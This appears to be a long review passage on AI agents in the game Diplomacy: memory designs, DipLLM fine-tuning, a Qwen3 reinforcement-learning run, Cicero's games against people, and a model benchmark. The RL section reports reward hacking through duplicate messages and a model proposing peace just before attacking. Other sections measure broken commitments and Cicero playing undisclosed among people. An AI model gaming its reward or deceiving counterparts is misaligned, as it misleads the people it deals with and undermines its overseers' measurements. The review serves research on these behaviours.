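Duffy and colleagues didn't test their diary or ratings separately, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks. The harness gives the model a summary in place of the log, and *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) supports that choice. It trained an agent to learn from its earlier attempts at a task and varied what it could remember of them.

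| What the agent remembered | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log of its actions | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Its own reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Sokoban and MineSweeper are puzzles, and Webshop simulates online shopping. Reflections alone gave the best results in all three, and adding the log made the results slightly worse. The researchers suggest that reflections are more concise and focused. But nobody in these tasks makes promises or tries to mislead the agent. In Diplomacy, the exact wording of an offer can matter, and a summary can lose it.

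*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which tests language models' social skills over a series of social situations, comes closer to negotiation. GPT-4o used a memory with three parts: an overview of earlier episodes, the negotiation strategies involved, and information about the other character. Removing any one of them hurt its performance in the harder scenarios. The information about the other character is the nearest equivalent of a relationship record, so this is some evidence that such records help, at least when they are longer than one word. Summaries of 300 words worked better than summaries of 50 or 1,000.

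More memory can also do harm. Chan cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which tested seven models in four games where cooperation is good for the group but tempting to abandon. Longer memories made the models more cautious and less cooperative in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. A Diplomacy agent that remembers every betrayal might likewise struggle to form the alliances it needs.

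Stronger models may depend less on a reflection step. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested agents in a donation game, where a player can give up a small amount so that another player gains a larger one, and the agents could gossip about one another. Without the reflection step, o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 still cooperated almost all the time, and several other models did so more than 90% of the time. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating entirely.

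Both models were also in the Diplomacy audit. Kimi-K2's record of broken promises there might have been worse without the diary, or better with a different one, so the audit measured the model and the scaffold together. The replay method that Duffy and colleagues used to compare prompts could help separate them. Researchers could replay one turn many times from the point after negotiation, giving the model its summary, the full messages, or neither, and count how often its orders match its promises.

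## Training a general language model on Diplomacy

Richelieu's self-play left the language model unchanged. Other researchers have taken a general language model and adjusted its weights by training it on Diplomacy. Cicero's dialogue model began in a similar way, but Cicero used a separate planner to choose its moves, while these researchers use one model to both choose moves and write messages.

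### One order at a time

*DipLLM* trains Llama 3, a general language model with eight billion parameters, to play no-press Diplomacy. The paper gives the number of possible choices per turn as between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴. The upper figure must combine the orders of all seven players, because a single player can have at most 17 units without having won, and 26 orders for each unit make about 10²⁴ combinations. Even 10²⁴ is far too many to learn from examples, because a model will rarely see the same combination twice.

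DipLLM chooses an order for one unit, adds it to the prompt, and moves on to the next unit. Researchers call this *autoregressive*, and language models write text the same way, one piece after another. In the paper's sample prompt, DipLLM plays Turkey and has already ordered two units to support its fleet in the Ionian Sea into Greece, where an Austrian army stands. Only a move to Greece would use both supports. The prompt lists six candidate orders for the fleet and ends with an unfinished sentence about the best one, which the model completes.

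The list leaves out some legal orders, such as moving to Albania or holding. When the researchers collected training data, their search kept at most six candidate orders per unit. If the same filter runs during matches, DipLLM picks only from orders that other software has already screened.

Choosing one order at a time doesn't have to harm coordination. Suppose Austria has armies in Vienna and Galicia, both next to a German army in Bohemia. To drive it out, one must attack while the other supports. In this invented example, a good policy gives the four combinations these probabilities:

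| | Galicia attacks | Galicia supports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna attacks | 5% | 60% | 65% |
| Vienna supports | 30% | 5% | 35% |

The model first orders Vienna to attack with probability 65%. Given that choice, it orders Galicia to support with probability 60/65, or 92%. Multiplying the two gives 60%, as in the table. The paper's first theorem proves that this works for any number of units. A model that chose the two orders independently would pair an attack with a support only about 55% of the time, compared with 90% in the table.

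### What the model learns to imitate

The training target is a policy like those piKL computes, written in a slightly different form:

π\*(*a*) ∝ exp(Q(*a*) + β · log τ(*a*))

Q(*a*) is again the expected score and τ the anchor policy, and β sets how much the anchor policy counts. To split this into single orders, the researchers give each order a weight equal to the sum of the weights of all combinations that include it and the orders already chosen. In the example, the weight for attacking from Vienna is 5 + 60 = 65.

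With a dozen units, that sum has too many terms to calculate. The researchers replace it with the weight of the combination the search selected, which here would be 60. This estimate is never too high, and it is close when one combination is much better than the rest. But it gives every order in a turn the same value, so a decisive attack counts no more than an irrelevant move.

The researchers collected their examples with DipNet, the network trained on about 150,000 human games. DipNet played the games and also served as the anchor policy for a piKL search with 256 rounds and 50 candidate combinations. The researchers then converted the results to text and fine-tuned Llama 3 to reproduce the orders, giving more weight to orders from higher-value combinations.

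A second theorem shows that in two-player games with opposed interests, players using this target come within β · δ of an equilibrium, where δ is the logarithm of one over the anchor policy's probability for its least likely combination. The researchers set β to 0.1, so if the anchor policy gives some combination a probability of one in a million, the margin is about 1.4. A sum-of-squares score can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in practice, and the case for DipLLM depends on its results in games.

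### How much data it needed

The paper's main claim is that DipLLM beats Cicero after training on 1.5% as much data. The researchers estimated how much data Cicero used from its use of processors, because Meta didn't publish an exact number. The 1.5% figure also seems to leave out the human games that DipNet learned from and the training of the value function that the search used. DipLLM needed little new data partly because it learned from programs that already had specialised training.

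Comparing DipLLM with DipNet gives a better idea of what the general model contributed. The researchers fine-tuned both on increasingly large sets of games and tested each against six copies of the original DipNet. DipNet was ahead at first, but DipLLM had overtaken it after 100 training games and led by 6.7% after 500. The two models learned by different methods, which may account for some of the lead.

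### DipLLM against Cicero and other programs

In the main test, the researchers drew the agents for their one-against-six games from a pool of five and turned off search for all of them. DNVI resembles DORA but started from a network that imitated people.

| Agent | Sum-of-squares score | Outright wins | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero without search | 20.8% | 20.5% | 29.4% |
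| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% | 59.9% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 62.3% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 68.8% |

The top two scores differ by 2.2 points, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.3, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But three of the five agents are weak, so the score partly measures how thoroughly an agent beats weak opponents. Turning off search also affects Cicero more than the other agents, because it removes Cicero's planner. The researchers consider the test fair because search could later be added to any of the agents.

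They also had DipLLM play without search against six copies of Cicero that used search. DipLLM's win rate stayed above one-seventh as they increased Cicero's number of search rounds, and it took 10–20% of Cicero's time per turn.

In an appendix to the DipLLM paper, DipLLM scores 16.7% without search, 18.1% with a small search of five simulated continuations, and 20.2% with ten. The appendix text lists the opponent as DipNet, but the table lists Cicero. The table is probably right, since DipLLM scored 29.4% against six DipNets in another test. If so, the six Ciceros averaged 13.9% each against DipLLM without search, which makes its lead modest. How much search Cicero used in these games is unclear.

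DipLLM won only 13.1% of those games outright, which doesn't necessarily contradict the claim about one-seventh. Some games end without a winner, so seven equal players would each win less than one-seventh of games outright. If a third of games were draws, each would win about 9.5%.

DipLLM's advantage over prompted general models was much larger. In a pool of four agents, it scored 60.7%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%. This is the clearest available evidence that training the weights improves tactical play, since DipLLM is a small model and two of its opponents were reasoning models. But all three opponents date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the match with later models.

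### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers tested the split into single orders and the fine-tuning separately, each time against six DipNets.

| One order at a time | Fine-tuned | Sum-of-squares score | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 0.8% | 80.8% |
| Yes | No | 9.9% | 53.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 29.4% | 29.0% |

Fine-tuning barely improved a model that had to write all its orders at once. Asking for one order at a time raised a model that had not been fine-tuned from nearly zero to about two-thirds of an equal share. But if only the one-at-a-time prompts included a shortlist of candidate orders, part of that gain came from the shortlist. Harnesses for prompted models could also ask for one order at a time, though the one by Duffy and colleagues asks for them all together.

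DipLLM's method reached 29.3% against six DipNets, and two standard training methods did worse. Proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning, reached 23.4%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 1.2%. The researchers blame noisy labels for this last result. They had labelled the pairs by the rewards that followed, and a good order can precede a loss if the other players' moves work against it.

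They also checked whether training had moved the model towards the search's choices. In the opening position, the search mostly moves the army in Munich to Silesia or the Ruhr. Llama 3 rarely chose either move before training but often did afterwards. The paper calls these English moves, but Munich is a German home centre, so the label is probably a mistake.

### What no-press games leave untested

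DipLLM never reads or writes messages, so its results don't show whether a fine-tuned model can negotiate, spot a lie or keep a promise, or whether it could still choose good orders while negotiating. Adding conversation would lengthen the prompts, and each unit needs its own prompt.

The model played only against programs, so the tests don't show how well it cooperates with people. Its anchor policy imitates people, which gives it some protection against DORA's trouble with unfamiliar partners, but only games against people would show whether that protection is enough. The comparisons also leave out Diplodocus, the no-press program that Bakhtin and colleagues tested against people. Cicero is a weaker benchmark for no-press play because Meta trained its value function for games in which allies coordinate by talking.

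DipLLM can deceive through its moves. The paper describes a game in which DipLLM played England against Cicero, which played France. DipLLM's armies in Burgundy and Picardy pinned French units while its fleets attacked the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic, and it then conquered France. The researchers picked this game as an illustration, and it is better evidence of good tactics than of a habit of deceiving.

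### Reinforcement learning with negotiation

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a general model, Qwen3-235B, trained in full-press games. Qwen3-235B is an open model with 235 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It played through the harness by Duffy and colleagues, using software tools to list legal orders, send messages, submit orders, keep a diary and end each phase.

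Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, published with a set of trained weights, lists nearly identical settings and almost certainly describes the same run. The model always played France, and six copies of Grok-4-fast, which did not learn, played the other powers.

The training method takes groups of 16 games that start from the same conditions and subtracts each group's average reward from the reward of each game in it. If the average is 4, the choices in a game that earned 7 get a score of +3 and become more likely, while the choices in a game that earned 2 become less likely. Each update used eight such groups, and the run had 25 updates.

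| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining or losing a supply centre | +1 or −1 |
| Each centre above France's starting three, in every phase | +0.2 |
| Sending a message in a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Sending a message in any other phase | −0.05 |
| Calling a tool incorrectly | −0.1 |
| Exceeding the limit on a game's total text | −0.5 |

The games stopped after ten phases, about three game years, so France had no realistic chance of reaching 18 centres. The reward was for early expansion, with a small bonus for talking.

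Over the run, the average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01 and France's average number of centres rose from 3.93 to 4.87. France has five centres if it takes Spain and Portugal, its usual first gains, so the model improved from a poor opening to an ordinary one. Good Start Labs notes that the run stopped after 25 of a planned 240 updates and had no separate test, so the numbers cover only training.

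Messages may account for part of the higher reward. If 4.87 is the number of centres at the end of a game, gaining and holding them can account for roughly 5.6 points at most, and the remaining 1.4 would have to come from at least 70 messages per game. If 4.87 is an average over the whole game, centres could account for nearly all of the reward.

Yan and colleagues found that the model had learned to send duplicate messages. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The model also began to write duplicate diary entries, even though these earned no reward, apparently because the habit had spread to a similar action.

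During training, the model learned to use the harness as well as to play Diplomacy. A second run with the same design stopped improving because the model never learned to correctly use the tool that ends a phase. A prompted model that understood the tools from the start wouldn't need to learn the harness, so the reward curve overstates the gain in skill at Diplomacy.

### How the researchers found the changes

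Each run produced 3,200 games of about 50,000 *tokens*, or pieces of text, each, which was too much for people to read. Yan and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* to search the text. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a large dictionary of *features*, using only a few at a time. Because so few are used at once, a feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as references to royalty.

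The researchers ran transcripts of Qwen3's games through Gemma 3, a model from Google, rather than examining Qwen3's internals. They used a published autoencoder for Gemma 3, whose roughly 262,000 features served as automatic tags on the text. For a sample of 900 games from the successful run, they calculated which tags became more or less common in Qwen3's own output as training went on. One language model described each tag, and another grouped related tags into themes. Separately, the researchers had language models summarise the games and suggest trends.

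The themes that became more common included:

- a Napoleonic style with royal titles and talk of empire, which increased sharply around the thirteenth update
- ultimatums, and messages dividing the map into "my area" and "your area"
- questions meant to draw out other players' plans
- corrections in the middle of the model's own reasoning
- messages in foreign languages, and garbled text

To test these suggestions, the researchers showed language models two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. They then asked again with a suggested trend as a hint. The hints significantly improved the models' answers for 26 of the 29 themes, but for only 3 of the 14 trends from the summaries. Three developers of the training environment had rated the summaries' suggestions as the most helpful, so a description of a model's behaviour can seem plausible and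 still be a poor guide to it.

A test with 32 volunteers gave more mixed results. The hint about dividing the map raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, and the hint about the imperial style raised it by 35. Other hints made them less accurate, partly because some of the passages didn't contain the behaviour the hint described. These figures are rough because each hint was tested on only five pairs of passages.

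The tags helped detect the failed run early. They separated the two runs from about the sixth update, while the rewards diverged only at the ninth. Most of that signal came from one feature, which marked correct use of the tool for ending a phase.

### Did the reward make the model less honest?

No published run seems to have rewarded a language model for winning alone. In the run that Yan and colleagues studied, the reward did not depend on whether the model kept its promises. It also gave the model a reason to break them, because if France betrayed a neighbour in the third year, it would gain a centre and the game would end before anyone could retaliate.

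The summaries suggested that the model increasingly proposed peace or a demilitarised zone immediately before attacking. In the test with language models, a hint about this kind of deception didn't help significantly. Volunteers who received a similar hint became 23 points less accurate.

Readers couldn't use deception to tell how far into training the model was when it wrote a short passage, but this is weak evidence about whether the model deceived more often as training went on. The passages were only 250 tokens long, and the order that breaks a promise will often be elsewhere in the transcript.

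The transcripts contain at least one example of double-dealing. In its diary for the first turn of a game, the model recorded an alliance with England against Germany and a formal agreement with Germany to keep out of Burgundy. The paper gives no comparable example from before training, though untrained models also make such deals. Each transcript includes the messages, the private diary and the orders, so researchers could use the method Duffy and colleagues applied to prompted models to measure how often the model broke promises before and after training.

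### Does the skill carry over?

Yan and colleagues tested whether an untrained model could use what the trained one had learned. They wrote ten of the behaviours into a prompt for an untrained Qwen3, along with examples from the trained model's messages and diary. Playing as France, the untrained model averaged 43.65 points on the harness's own score with these additions and 38.20 without them.

The paper reports a significant difference between the prompts (p = 0.006) from ten games each, but that p-value fits 20 games per prompt. With ten, the same averages and spreads would give about 0.05, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests. If the result holds, a model can get some of what it would learn in a training run from a page of text. The additions to the prompt overlap with the aggressive prompts that Duffy and colleagues wrote by hand.

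Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, claims that training on Diplomacy also helps with unrelated work. Duffy reports that Qwen3-235B improved by over 10% on other games, including Hanabi and Wordle, after fine-tuning on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. The model also improved on Tau2, which tests customer support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial tasks such as equipment maintenance. Duffy suggests that Diplomacy trains a model to keep track of context, adapt to shifting priorities and communicate strategically, which customer support also requires.

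The freely readable part of the article gives no scores for the last two tests and doesn't describe how the comparison was made. Duffy also has a commercial interest in the result. According to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), Duffy runs Good Start Labs, which uses games to produce training data for AI companies.

Practice with tools could explain the improvement just as well. In the training run, Qwen3 made long series of tool calls and lost points for malformed ones, and customer support agents also work through tools. *Corecraft* reports a similar gain without a board game. After training on simulated business tasks, a model improved by 7.4% on the retail part of the same customer support benchmark and 4.5% on a test of tool calls. Training one copy of a model on full-press Diplomacy and another on no-press games with the same tools would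 show how much the negotiation adds.

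## Results against people and against other agents

Scores from a training run show whether a model is improving against a fixed set of opponents, but they are weak evidence of how well it would play against people. Of the programs that negotiate, only Cicero seems to have a published record in games with human players.

### Cicero in an online league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of a blitz league on webDiplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took less than two hours. Over 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages and faced 82 different people.

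| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cicero's average sum-of-squares score | 25.8% |
| Average score of its 82 opponents | 12.4% |
| Rank among participants with more than one game | top 10% |
| Rank among the 19 participants with five or more games | 2nd |
| Place in an eight-game tournament within the league | 1st of 21 |

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* emphasises that Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average. Every game divides the same 100 points, so any points Cicero gains also lower its opponents' average. If Cicero takes 25.8%, the other six players must average 12.4%. A more cautious comparison is with the equal share of 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

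Cicero's 40 games are a small sample because Diplomacy results vary so much. Diplodocus-High's average over 50 games against people had a standard error of four points. If Cicero's scores varied as much from game to game, its average had a standard error of about 4.5 points and was about two and a half standard errors above an equal share. Cicero was therefore very likely better than the average league player, but its exact rank is much less certain.

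The ranking among people who played more than one game is especially noisy, because someone can easily reach the top with two lucky games. Second place among the 19 regular participants is better evidence, though that group is small.

The tournament result is weaker evidence of skill, because participants could play up to six games and only their best three counted. A player who scored 60%, 40% and 20% and then nothing in three more games would average 20% overall but 40% over the best three, and would rank above a player who scored 25% every time. Only six participants played five or more games, so most of the others also had fewer chances at a high score.

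### What five-minute turns and a hidden identity did

Cicero and its partners exchanged an average of 292 messages per game. A game had at most sixteen rounds of movement, so they exchanged at least 18 messages per round, or roughly one every 16 seconds of a five-minute negotiation. At that pace, a person writing to several neighbours has little time to check their orders. Cicero's planner recalculates its orders after every message, so the format probably gave Cicero a tactical advantage that it would partly lose in slower games.

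Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or got the position wrong, and Meta's researchers suspect that players overlooked these mistakes because they were in a hurry and because people occasionally make similar ones. The researchers expect longer negotiation periods to be a harder test, since players then discuss their plans in more detail.

Ending games after 1908 may also have helped Cicero, because its planner takes little account of damaged relationships and a short game gives an angry neighbour fewer turns to retaliate, with hardly any in the last year.

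webDiplomacy tells its users that the site has taken part in AI research. But Meta didn't tell players that a particular game included a program, and it revealed Cicero's identity only at the end of the research. The site also hid usernames during games, so someone whom Cicero had attacked in one game couldn't recognise it in the next. No player wrote anything during a game to suggest that they took Cicero for a program. After one game, a player mentioned in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this didn't lead others to detect it.

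Cicero scored 25.8% against people who treated it as another person. Players who know that a program is in the game may trust it less, lie to it more readily or unite against it.

### Games in which people expected a program

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested Cicero under those conditions. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them beforehand that they would face a computer. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. People filled 69 seats and played for more than 200 hours in total, while Cicero filled 99 seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league, and games typically ended after fourteen rounds of movement.

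Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that it nearly always wins and that this strongly suggests superhuman strategy. Its advantage was clear but much smaller than the win total suggests, because copies of Cicero held 59% of the seats. Each copy won about 20% of the time and each person about 6%. If people and Cicero had been equally good, a copy of Cicero would have won about 14 games, and chance would produce 20 or more wins about one time in a hundred.

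The average number of supply centres at the end also favoured Cicero, by very different amounts for different powers.

| Power | People | Cicero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people keep up with Cicero when a power needs careful coordination of armies and fleets, as Italy does, and fall behind when it needs less, as with Austria and its short coastline. Turkey doesn't fit this well, because it also needs both kinds of unit and Cicero still led by nearly six centres. The averages for individual powers are also unreliable. Only five people played England, for example, while 14 played France. Austria and Turkey may be the powers people most often collapsed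 early with, since an average of about one centre means many must have finished with none.

### Does Cicero win by talking?

Before the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues had Cicero play 180 games against itself to find out how much its messages were worth. In each game, three randomly chosen powers could send messages and the other four played without any. The three talking powers used one of three kinds of message, with 60 games for each:

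- Cicero's normal messages
- only messages about game actions, in a structured notation
- random messages from old human games, matched by power and year but usually unrelated to the position

Structured messages did best among the ways of communicating, gaining a power an estimated 0.2 extra supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the middle-ranking power, had a much larger estimated effect of 2.8 centres.

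The experiment is good evidence that Cicero can do well on tactics alone, but weaker evidence that conversation doesn't help against people. Copies of Cicero share a planner and a value function, so each can already predict the others fairly well and has less to learn from a message. People don't share Cicero's planner, and a player who never answered them in a full-press game would probably find few allies. No version of Cicero without messages played against people, so those games can't directly separate the effects of talk and tactics.

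The researchers measured how often talk changed a player's plans. Before each negotiation, every person entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers took Cicero's planned orders from its logs. Afterward, they compared these plans with the final orders. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the suggested move and then made it. The software that translates messages into a structured notation identified the suggestions and commitments.

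| Sender and recipient | Messages | Commitments broken, as a share of messages | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages, but people persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did. The detection software is reasonably accurate, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. The gap in persuasion rates is too large to be due to chance alone, given roughly 180 suggestions between people and 560 from Cicero to people.

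Two features of the experiment may make Cicero look less persuasive than it is. The human players knew that some of their opponents were programs, and may therefore have discounted their suggestions. Cicero also tends to propose moves it already considers fairly likely, so it will often suggest what the recipient was going to do anyway. Such a suggestion can't succeed under the researchers' definition, even though it may help the two players coordinate by confirming a shared plan.

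### Lies, suspicion and broken commitments

The people in these games also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each one they received as true or a lie. Cicero's messages have no labels for intent, so the only evidence of whether they were lies comes from the recipients' suspicions and the software's check for broken commitments.

People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. People sent one another 45 messages that they themselves marked as lies, and the recipients spotted five. The recipients also wrongly suspected 157 other messages, so only about 3% of their suspicions were correct, barely better than the 2% expected from random guessing. The higher suspicion of Cicero is therefore better evidence of the impression it made than of its honesty.

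People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of all the messages people sent were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people, but most of the messages went to Cicero. Lies made up about 5.3% of the messages to Cicero and 2.0% of those to people. People were still more than twice as likely to lie to Cicero, which supports the concern that Cicero looked stronger in Meta's games because players weren't told it was an AI. The researchers attribute the difference to people believing that Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge.

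By the software's count, Cicero broke its commitments less often per message than people did. But Cicero wrote nearly twice as many messages, about 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for a person. The number of broken commitments per seat was therefore almost the same, at 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for a person. The software's precision in detecting broken commitments was only 0.51, so about half of these cases weren't real. It also compares only single moves, so it misses cases where a player agrees to an alliance and then ignores the agreement. In one game, it couldn't detect that a person playing Italy had accepted Cicero's offer of an alliance and deceived Cicero.

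Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero, but their evidence is much stronger for persuasion than for deception.

People also had to guess which of their opponents were programs. The researchers scored these guesses with an F-score, which penalises both missed programs and false accusations. The score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. They conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so if the score measures how well people found the programs, someone who accused everybody would get about 0.8. The higher rate of lies to Cicero is better evidence that people could tell the difference, or at least thought they could.

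### The benchmark for prompted models

No published tests have prompted models play against people in full-press Diplomacy. The largest set of results comes from the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, in which each model plays France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. Each game ends by game year 1925 at the latest.

They summarise a game in a single number, the *Game Score*:

Game Score = years survived + supply centres + (1925 − year of the win, if the model wins)

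The formula in the paper uses calendar years, but the reported averages of 29 to 41 are only possible if 1900 counts as year zero. A model still on the board at the end of 1925 therefore gets 25 points for surviving alone.

| France's result | Years | Centres | Bonus | Game Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Survives with 1 centre | 25 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| Survives with 5 centres | 25 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
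| Survives with 17 centres | 25 | 17 | 0 | 42 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |

The last row uses the formula as printed, which credits a winner with all 25 years because it was never eliminated. If the software instead stops counting a winner's years when the game ends, a win in 1915 earns 15 + 18 + 10 = 43 points, the same as a win in 1925, so winning earlier earns no extra points.

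Survival makes up most of a typical score, so good and bad players seem closer in skill than they are. The table below subtracts the 25 points for survival. It also gives each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

| Model | Game Score | Score above 25 | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 16.2 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 15.6 | 1420 |
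| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 14.5 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 14.1 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 14.0 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 13.1 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 10.4 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 7.8 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 7.3 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 6.6 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 6.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 4.4 | 1340 |

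o3's full score is 40% higher than Gemma 3 12B's, and the part of its score above 25 is nearly four times as large. If Gemma survived every game, it finished with an average of at most 4.4 centres, fewer than the five that France normally has after taking Spain and Portugal, so it hardly expanded in 25 years of play against weak opponents.

The benchmark can separate the stronger half of the models from the weaker half, but it can't rank the best ones. The top six are within 3.1 points of one another, about the size of their margins of error. Duffy and colleagues note that more games or a later end date would separate them better.

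They also report that larger models do best and that Game Scores correlate with Chatbot Arena ratings (r = 0.65), which account for about 42% of the variation in Game Scores. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve models but finished sixth in Diplomacy, ahead of the much larger and higher-rated Qwen3-235B. General ability clearly helps, but with only twelve models the correlation is uncertain.

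France was also a favourable choice. It was worth 2.8 more centres than Russia when Cicero played against itself, and people did best against Cicero when they played France. A model that expands well from France's sheltered corner may do badly as Austria, which has to find allies immediately. Duffy and colleagues list testing only France as a limitation, and recommend testing all seven powers and adding human or more varied AI opponents.

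### With and without messages

In no-press games, where players cannot exchange messages, o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65 points (p = 0.79), which seems to support Duffy and colleagues' suspicion that o3's good relations with its neighbours held it back.

The two results aren't enough to show that messages made a difference. The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.3 points for the first lead and 2.4 for the second. The lead shrank by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the change could easily be chance, even though one lead was statistically significant and the other wasn't. Reliably detecting a change of this size would take perhaps ten times as many games.

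The standard errors suggest that games with messages vary more. This is plausible, since a single early agreement can decide which neighbour France fights. If so, researchers need more full-press games than no-press games to measure the same difference in skill.

The tone of a model's messages didn't predict its score either. Duffy and colleagues used a small emotion classifier to measure how aggressive four models' messages were over 20 games each. Kimi-K2 was aggressive from early on and then levelled off, Qwen3 became more aggressive as games went on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed calm. Kimi-K2 and Gemini finished second and third, about one point apart, while Mistral-Small, which was as calm as Gemini, finished second from last. The researchers conclude that none of these styles was more successful than the others.

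### Which negotiation tactics go with success?

Among people, the content of messages is related to results, but only loosely. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, from December 2025, studied 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy. Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, marked whether each message used any of eight tactics. The researchers had first tested several models and prompts against their own labels for 128 messages. The models agreed moderately well with the researchers' labels, and better than paid crowd workers did.

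Each of the eight tactics correlated positively with the change in a player's number of supply centres in the year the player used it.

| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained in the year |
|---|---|
| Discussing plans and moves | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 |
| Sharing information about third players | 0.18 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 |
| Paying compliments | 0.15 |
| Reassuring the other player | 0.15 |
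| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 |

These relationships are weak. Even the strongest accounts for less than 6% of the variation in centres gained. Models that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were correct about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple guess.

Much of the pattern may come from how much people write. Players who used more of any tactic also wrote more, and a player with no future in the game has little reason to write. After the researchers accounted for message length, discussing moves and building rapport still had clearly positive effects, but the effects of reassurance, personal thoughts and information about third players became slightly negative. The researchers conclude that players were sceptical of emotional appeals, though rapport, which they classify as an emotional appeal, had the second-largest positive effect.

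Eventual winners with five or six centres used noticeably more of the tactics than randomly chosen losers who had the same number of centres at the time, so the difference isn't just a result of being ahead on the board. It still doesn't show that the talking caused the wins. A player with good tactical ideas will have more moves to propose, and neighbours may also write more to a player they expect to do well.

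The study then tested three language models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had each model write a reply in place of one player. They compared how often the models and the people used each tactic per sentence. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, was closest to the people. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, mainly on mathematics and code, was furthest from them.

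All three models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. The researchers also describe differences that their categories don't capture. People joked, teased, hedged and went back to old agreements, while the models wrote confident proposals and stock phrases such as "Let us continue to work together".

The models wrote more like people after fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from turns after which the writer had gained centres. The effect was small by one measure of distance from human writing, which fell by 2.2% for the R1 imitation and 0.7% for Magistral. The models became better at rapport, compliments and apologies, but their messages still lacked reassurance and personal thoughts.

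None of these models played a game, and the researchers state that they didn't test whether a more human style wins more often. Cicero's record gives some reason to doubt that it does. Its dialogue model imitated highly rated human players, yet people who expected a program in the game accepted its suggestions half as often as they accepted one another's. Persuasion may depend partly on choosing what to propose and on having kept earlier promises, which a model can't learn from the wording of messages alone.

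### Newer models and missing opponents

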